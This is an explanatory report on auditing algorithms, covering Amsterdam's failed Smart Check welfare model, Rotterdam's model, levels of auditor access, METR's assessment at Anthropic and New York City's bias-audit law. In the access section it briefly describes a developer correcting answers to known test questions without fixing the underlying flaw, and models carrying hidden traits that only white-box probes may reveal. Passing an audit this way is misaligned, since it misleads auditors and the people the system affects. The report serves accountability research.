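Amsterdam also chose its own measures when it tested Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate, but it let reporters repeat the tests. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes its eight months of analysis. It covers the training data, a trial run without consequences for applicants, and a live pilot.

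### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

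The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of applications. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations, have a larger share of them be justified, and show less bias than caseworkers did. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

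### Warnings in the training data

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. A model trained on so many positive cases gives scores that are too high for everyday use. If the two populations differ only in their base rates, an auditor can correct a score $s$ to a realistic probability $q$ by rescaling the odds:

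$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p_{\text{live}}/(1-p_{\text{live}})}{p_{\text{train}}/(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

With base rates of 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in use, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. The calculation is rough because 7 per cent is the share that staff flagged, and the investigated cases surely differed from the rest in other ways too. But it was enough to show the city that a threshold based on the training data could flag far too many people.

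The labels were a second warning, because the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. An auditor could have measured how often investigators disagreed by asking two of them to judge the same files separately. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect one group, the model would also have learned that bias from their labels.

However, this was not enough to predict which groups the model would be biased against. When the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first model, trained on past investigations, was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

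### Four measures of the first model

The city found the model's bias in May 2022, when its analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
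| False positive rate: wrong flags among people who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags among all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrong flags among the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates. The percentages imply that, by the city's labels, 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this comparison merited investigation. Both rates are far above 7 per cent, so these cases resembled the training data more than they resembled ordinary applications.

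The city chose the last measure, the false positive share. Needless investigations harm people, and officials wanted each group to bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Their choice is defensible, but it makes the result depend heavily on the labels. For a group with base rate $p$:

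$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times FPR$$

The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 18 percentage points in the false positive rate but only 4 in the false positive share, because the labels recorded fewer blameless people among the non-Dutch. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant. If caseworkers had also labelled too many non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the city's measure would have left out the burden on those wrongly labelled.

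Even so, the measure detected worrying differences between groups. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

### How the city reweighted the data

To correct the bias by nationality, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

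An invented example shows how such weights can work. Suppose 450 of 1,000 Western applicants and 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants have the label "worthy", which is 52.5 per cent overall. A developer can count each worthy Western case as 1.17 cases and each worthy non-Western case as 0.88, then weight the remaining cases so that each group still totals 1,000. In the weighted data, 52.5 per cent of each group is labelled "worthy", so the model is less likely to treat features associated with nationality as signs of risk. The weights correct an error if the original difference came from biased labels, but introduce one if the difference was real. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the developer needs evidence about the labels to tell whether the difference was real.

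The method worked on the city's own measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often, and a model that flags more borderline Dutch cases and fewer borderline non-Dutch ones will usually widen the gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together.

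The city did not try to correct other biases. The model still wrongly flagged men more often, and its gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The reporters found the effect on parents, which the city had missed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, criticises this kind of correction in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. A developer can meet a numerical target in countless ways, many of which have little to do with the reason for wanting equality. Smart Check illustrates the concern, since the city met its target for nationality without finding out why the original gap existed.

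The results nevertheless convinced the team. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What happened in the live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The register lists the pilot as running from April to July.

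The bias reversed, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to merit investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023.

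The city's own summary is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. But if the model flagged more people and was right about as often, it must have produced more false positives in total. The two accounts are compatible only if the city meant the proportion of flags that were wrong, which the pilot had aimed to reduce and which could have fallen slightly.

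It is also unclear what the model's results were compared with. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But according to the Pulitzer Center's story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

Some of the faults could have come to light earlier:

| Fault | How it came to light | Earliest check that could have found it |
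|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low for ordinary applications | Live pilot | Data audit comparing base rates |
| Labels open to interpretation | The city's own admission | Data audit with a second person labelling |
| First model's bias against men and non-Dutch people | Trial run | Model audit |
| Wider gap for parents | Reporters' tests | Model audit that included parenthood |
| Reversed bias | Live pilot | Repeated checks on new applications |
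| Doubtful need for the tool | Advice from outsiders | System audit before development |

A second trial on new applications, again without consequences for applicants, might have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone. No one could have predicted the reversal from the data alone, although the unreliable labels were a reason to distrust any correction based on them.

### Why the bias may have reversed

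Chance could explain part of the reversal. Lighthouse Reports does not give group sizes in its written account, but the total of nearly 1,600 applications limits how large the groups could be. Suppose half came from women and half from men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a ratio of 1.22. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.92 to 1.61, which includes 1, meaning no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men and the ratio stayed the same, the interval would be 1.01 to 1.47, which just excludes 1. The evidence of bias against women is therefore weak unless wrong flags were very common. The comparison by nationality is probably even less certain if one group was much smaller than the other.

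The original bias may also have been less certain than it looked. The four published percentages for each group correspond to whole numbers of people only at certain group sizes, the smallest being 345 non-Dutch and 1,599 Dutch applicants. At those sizes, the gap in false positive rates would be far too large to be due to chance. But the gap in the city's chosen measure would have an interval from about −0.4 to +8.3 percentage points, which includes zero, though larger groups would narrow that interval.

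Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. A higher threshold might also have widened or narrowed the gaps between groups, but nobody knows which.

The fall in the base rate does not by itself explain the reversal. When almost everyone in both groups is blameless, the false positive share is nearly the same as the false positive rate. A model that equalised the share on the earlier cases, with false positive rates of 26 and 34 per cent, would then wrongly flag more non-Dutch applicants if those rates carried over, but the pilot found the opposite. Reweighting by nationality does not fully explain the reversal either, because the gap between men and women also reversed.

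Both the pilot and the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In both cases, city staff judged which flags were wrong. They may have found grounds for investigation more readily in the files of men and non-Dutch applicants, in which case fewer flags on those groups would have counted as mistakes. The city could have tested this by having other investigators judge the files again with names and nationalities removed.

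The pilot also gave only three months of data and took place more than a year after the last application in the trial run. Applicants may have changed in the meantime, but it would have been hard to separate such a change from seasonal variation or luck over so short a period.

### What the reporters could check

European data protection law prevented the city from giving reporters individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, the reporters instead sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. The reporters received confusion matrices by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood for the training, trial and pilot data, with results for the model before and after reweighting. They already had the model and its code, so they could recalculate the city's chosen measure and apply others to the same results.

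Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might help people with a migration background overall and still leave women in that group worse off. The totals cannot show whether this happened, because they appear in separate matrices for gender and citizenship, with no results for combinations of the two.

The reporters also had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of altered numbers, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. However, officials could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same. These problems weaken conclusions about small gaps more than the broad finding that the correction did not hold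 up in use.

### Competing readings of the failure

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results necessarily justified scrapping Smart Check. The team could not say definitely that the model was free of discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The uncertainty about the reversal partly supports him, because a longer trial could have tested a higher threshold and shown whether the new bias lasted. But the city could have run that trial without letting the model influence real investigations.

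De Zwart thought more testing would not address the main problem. In early November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that Smart Check would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it needed the system enough to justify that risk. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had reached a similar view in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response to the council's criticism, the team dropped some variables, including age, but continued the project.

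These objections do not depend on the pilot's error rates. A model that treated all groups equally could still be unnecessary or too intrusive, and the council raised that question more than a year before the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, but the pilot gave little support for that figure, since the model's flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers'.

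Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that by dropping it, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, who audits AI systems, asked why people hold such systems to a higher standard than staff. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

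The evidence justifies stopping Smart Check as it stood in 2023, because the model had failed to meet the goals of fewer investigations and less bias. Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not make the process fair, but that doesn't mean the city should have kept the model. One short pilot with a badly set threshold cannot show whether a fair version was possible.

### Rotterdam's untested model

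Reporters obtained a different combination of evidence in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the model. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the source code of some charts.

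A simple count revealed a fault in the training data. Only 52 people in it were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and younger people got higher scores. Rotterdam also had a sample of recipients chosen at random for investigation, which Amsterdam's training data lacked. About 21 per cent of the people in that sample had broken the rules, compared with around half of those in the training data.

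The reporters had the model, so they could change one characteristic in a person's record and keep the rest the same. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. It was 1.25 times as likely to flag the female versions. When they changed the variables for Dutch language skills, it was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch. But they did not have the recorded outcomes of past investigations, so they could not calculate false positive rates or find out whether these flags were more often wrong.

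Rotterdam's code included a test for whether groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city also told the reporters that it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove, so it apparently checked for bias in some other way. Rotterdam's own auditors had earlier found the measures against bias well thought out, according to the city's account, which the Dutch government reported in a 2021 answer to parliament published in Officiële bekendmakingen. The government also said that nationality was not among the inputs, though the model deployed in 2020 and 2021 used gender, age and around 20 variables on language.

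## What limits what an auditor can examine?

The reporters' findings in Amsterdam and Rotterdam depended on which records they could get. Any auditor's findings likewise depend on access, who sets the terms, how much time the auditor has, and which parts of the system the audit covers.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor of the CV tool could only submit applications and read the scores. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the intermediate values it computes for each input, and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box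 access covers information about how the developer made the model and how customers use it, such as training data, source code, design documents and the results of in-house tests.

White-box access does not include outside-the-box information. An auditor who holds every weight of the CV tool still can't tell which offices the 50,000 old applications came from. The four types of audit therefore need different kinds of access, and not simply more or less of the same kind. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind allows, which implies roughly these minimums:

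| Audit | Least access needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | The data and records of its collection (outside-the-box) | How the finished model behaves |
| Model audit | Black-box queries with test cases, or past outputs by group; true outcomes for error rates | Why groups differ; rare failures |
| System audit | Trial runs, documents, logs and interviews (black-box and outside-the-box) | The model's inner workings |
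| Continuous audit | Whatever its object requires, at every check, with a record of changes | Changes that nobody logged |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors of a trained model should always have at least black-box access. Black-box queries produce results from the system itself, do not require the auditor to understand its design, and put fewer of the developer's secrets at risk than deeper access does.

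Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they test only the ones they think of. They also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for signs of this. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess, from the model's intermediate values, whether the user has expressed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, but a classifier can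 also fail because it is too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can calculate the CV tool's impact ratio from its outputs, and seeing the weights would not make the ratio more accurate. The auditor has much more reason to look inside a model when arguing that it has no hidden trait, such as the preferences that models can pick up from lists of numbers. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access, but their point about untested inputs still holds.

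### What poor data does to an audit

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in which they already knew the right answer, then made the auditor's data worse. They chose one of the simplest tasks, comparing a model's outputs for two racial groups.

One of the researchers' two datasets covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and audited it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also built versions with very large ones.

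They gave the imaginary auditor three levels of access, each of which has real precedents:

- **Totals only.** The auditor gets a confusion matrix for each group. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such totals to examine a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
- **Individual records with the model's predictions.** ProPublica had this for COMPAS.
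- **Individual records without predictions.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, trains a replica and audits that. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, did something comparable in 2023 when it rebuilt a family benefits agency's fraud model and tried it on invented profiles.

The researchers then tested five ways in which data can lose quality:

| Loss | What the researchers did | Main result |
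|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Kept as little as 1 per cent of the records | Estimates varied widely below 1,000 people |
| Missing features | Removed the model's inputs, weakest first | Large disparities looked smaller |
| Missing values | Deleted 1 to 60 per cent of the values of the five main inputs, for the disadvantaged group only | Fair models looked unfair; very unfair ones looked slightly fairer |
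| Privacy noise | Added random amounts to the totals | Mostly reliable, except with very strong noise or small samples |
| Synthetic data | Replaced real people with artificial records | Existing disparities shrank or disappeared |

A small sample could even make a model appear to disadvantage the wrong group. The parole model labelled Black people as likely to reoffend about 7 percentage points more often than White people. In over 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 per cent of samples of 500, the model appeared to disadvantage White people instead.

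Those percentages probably overstate the risk in an audit of one fixed model, because Zaccour and colleagues combined results from different splits of the data and resampled each audit set many times, which adds variation. The model flags about 70 per cent of people, so the usual sampling error formula implies that roughly 1 per cent of random samples of 1,000, and 5 per cent of samples of 500, would point the wrong way. Small samples are still risky, especially when the real gap is narrow.

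Missing inputs are harder to notice than a small sample, because an auditor who doesn't know the model's full list of inputs can't tell that one is absent. In the insurance data, estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed two or three of the least important inputs, compared with five to seven in the parole data.

Auditing with a replica takes more data because the auditor has to use some of it to train the replica. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 2.6 times as many records to match the original audit closely. A real auditor who guessed the wrong model type or settings would do worse.

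Synthetic data misled auditors most consistently. Programs generate it by learning the patterns in real records and producing artificial records that resemble them. One of the four programs tested, PrivBayes, produced data that always made treatment look equal, however unequal the model was. The other three understated the difference in treatment. This matters in practice because the consultancy Deloitte and the organisation Algorithm Audit have both presented synthetic data as a tool for audits.

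### Why noisy totals can be better than records

Zaccour and colleagues added the privacy noise with a method called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the published totals about one person's record. Before releasing a count $n$, the organisation adds a random amount that may be positive or negative:

$$\tilde n = n + Z, \qquad \text{average size of } Z = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

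$\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection but adds more noise. The noise changes each count by 2 people on average at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and by 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An error of 20 people is half a percentage point in a group of 4,000 and 20 percentage points in a group of 100.

This explains why the totals remained useful in most settings. Estimates were generally reliable even at a privacy budget of 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, but with 1,000 people the budget had to be about 0.5. The exact limits for small samples are less certain because the paper's results table gives the same figures for 1,000 and 5,000 people in both low-disparity cases, which looks like a copying error.

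The organisation calculates its totals from all its real records, with every input included. An auditor who receives individual records may get only a small sample, with columns removed to protect privacy. The confusion matrices are enough to compare selection rates or error rates, so for these comparisons, large totals with a little noise can be more accurate than incomplete records. With complete records on enough people, an auditor could calculate the same totals and also investigate further.

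Totals alone don't show why a gap exists, for example whether it comes from one kind of vacancy. Testing a different label, as Obermeyer's team did with the health tool, also requires more than totals. Totals also have the limits the reporters met in Amsterdam, where combinations of groups were missing and the city did the counting. Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend publishing totals as a first check, alongside deeper access for auditors.

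Their simulations also assume that somebody recorded each person's race. Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Kallus and colleagues which found that guesses are a poor substitute when nobody did. But recording race also creates a risk, because the organisation then has to protect sensitive data.

### When the auditee sets the terms

An outside auditor usually needs the auditee's permission to see records, and many organisations refuse. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government did not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system. The British government stopped using an immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never released further information about it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, ended an investigation of Instagram under pressure from its owner, Meta.

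A company that cooperates with an audit can still choose which question the auditor examines. This matters for vendors of automated hiring tools, because buyers have little other evidence to judge them by. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cites research by Raghavan and colleagues that found limited, hard-to-compare evidence behind these vendors' fairness claims.

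*What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes the game-based screening test that Pymetrics sold. A client's best employees in a role played the games, and a model learned from their results to score how well each applicant fitted the role. Pymetrics also built its own software, audit-AI, to check its models against US hiring guidelines.

In 2020 Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics' screening, and they published the results in 2021. The company funded the audit, and some of its employees co-authored the paper. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), employees introduced the auditors to the system and helped them with the code. The auditors then reached their judgement without the company, but it had a chance to update its AI before they announced the outcome. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, with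 stated qualifications and limitations.

Cooperation gave the auditors a view of the code that outsiders rarely get, and fixing a fault before publication helps applicants sooner. But the auditors checked whether pymetrics kept its commitment to fairness, and an employer would also want to know whether people who do well at the games do well at the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) criticises fairness tests for assuming that a tool is competent. A program that scored applicants at random would be useless, but in a large enough pool its impact ratio would be close to 1.

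Pymetrics also trained a separate model for each client. Passing the company's method therefore did not show that any one employer's hiring would pass, because the applicants and the use of the scores would differ. The auditors stated the audit's limits, but an employer who hears only that the vendor "passed" could easily miss them.

HireVue made this problem worse when it announced the results of its ORCAA audit in January 2021. The company reported that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, but ORCAA had examined only one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, read the audit and argued that it did not support such a general conclusion. The audit had not covered facial analysis, which HireVue dropped in response to critics, saying it added little to its predictions. ORCAA's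 choice to study one use was reasonable, because the harm an algorithm can do depends on where people use it, but the audit did not justify HireVue's broad claim.

Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it creates unjustified trust and discourages further scrutiny. The danger is greatest when the public learns an audit's result without knowing what the audit set out to test.

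### Parts that belong to different companies

A vendor may refuse to let even its customers see the model. The employer that buys the CV tool might receive only scores, so it can't show an auditor the model. It can still provide the applications, scores and recruiters' decisions, which are enough to compare selection rates. The vendor rarely knows how well the people its customers hired performed. The University of Michigan could check Epic's sepsis model only because the hospital had both the scores and the patients' records.

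Divided ownership also leads to disputes about what an audit should include. The vendor could call the threshold the employer's decision, and the employer could call it part of the product. If each hires an auditor for its own part, both audits could leave out the threshold, even though the tool's impact ratio depends on it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some frontier AI companies now give outsiders far more access, but restrict what they may publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment is closest to a system audit because its subject was a research operation rather than a product.

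According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw internal training figures and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

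METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential information could speed up other AI developers.

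Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. The published analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny notes that other methods give between 1.1 and 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress can accelerate further. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

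In late November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't judge how much redaction each purpose required.

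The access still produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the speed had already more than doubled. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

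Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw.

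Gyges wrote in September, before the assessment came out. METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, as it had in May, when it judged that the conclusion of a previous Anthropic risk report was not adequately supported by the report itself (METR, 2026). The social ties have evidently not kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. The objection about revocable access still stands, because an auditor who depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid losing it.

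### Remedies and what they cost

Companies often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a remote connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real ones, much as Amsterdam's officials ran the reporters' code. The developer has to build and maintain the connection. Some harmless-looking requests could also let an auditor reconstruct the model, so someone has to settle disputes about which requests are too risky.

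Auditors can also work inside the company's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors, about 300 in all, visit nuclear facilities. On-site work is more flexible than remote testing but takes more travel and time. The auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, as employees already do. Employees may be a greater risk to confidentiality than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them.

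Neither arrangement helps if the company refuses to take part, which is the argument for a legal right of access. Zaccour and colleagues favour rules that make an organisation justify withholding data, and that protect privacy when results are published, not by limiting what the auditor sees. Such rights need enforcement, and data protection authorities may already have the power to audit algorithms but often lack the resources. More people would also handle sensitive records, so auditors would need secure systems, and there would have to be penalties for misuse.

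A regulator could also choose the auditor, or at least set rules about conflicts of interest, as US law does for financial auditors. Auditors would then depend less on favourable results to win their next contract. The audits would still need funding, perhaps from a fee on the whole industry. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could also exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both expertise and independence as requirements, and independence includes holding no shares in the company under evaluation. The two can be hard to combine in a small field. Goodfire, one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its work from inside, had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it.

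Publishing the scope of an audit is easier than any of these. A useful statement would list the version tested, the dates, the access granted and refused, who paid, and which questions the auditor could not answer. The company would have to include those limits whenever it advertised the result. This would make a claim like HireVue's easier to challenge, though it would not give the auditor more evidence.

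*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research has agreed to terms of this kind for its own four-month assessment at OpenAI. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

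## Which types of audit do laws require?

A law that requires a company to admit an auditor also specifies what the auditor must examine. Several recent AI laws instead leave the checking to the company.

| Law | Required check | Who does it | Nearest type | Left unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Independent auditor | Model audit | Error rates, age, disability, whether scores predict good work |
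| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | Data, accuracy, human oversight, monitoring after sale | The provider | Parts of all four types, but with no outside auditor | Whatever the provider overlooks |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and products | The same | An authorised outside body | Data and system audit | How each customer uses the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly audit of legal compliance | Independent firm, paid by the platform | System audit, repeated | Smaller platforms; harms outside the legal duties |
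| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Independent third party | Audit of procedures | Whether the safety plan is good enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 | Published safety plan and incident reports | The developer | None | Whether the reports are true |

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months. Since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a fine of up to \$500 for a first violation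 and \$500 to \$1,500 for each later one, and it counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation.

The test is a model audit. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

The median may be far from the cutoff score the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the employer could still post 0.92.

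The auditor doesn't have to check where the training data came from, whether the scores predict good work, or what recruiters do with them. A poor result has no direct consequence either. The city's guidance explains that the law requires no particular action after an audit, although laws against discrimination still apply. One of the city's own worked examples, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. (The group has only 12 people, so the figure is very uncertain.)

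### Tools and groups outside the law

The required categories leave out age, disability and pregnancy. An auditor may skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary includes the group's numbers and the reason for skipping it. Software that searches a CV bank or invites people to apply is exempt, because the law covers only people who have applied for a specific job.

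The largest gap comes from the definition of a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 70 on a CV tool therefore needs an audit. Another employer could use the same tool without one if its recruiters read every application and give the score no more weight than experience, even if the tool produces the same disparities.

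Employers decide for themselves which description fits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not use such a tool, may use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at \$547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could supply evidence for one. Published audits therefore probably show better results than average.

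### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all the audits its six researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but the team published its data and code.

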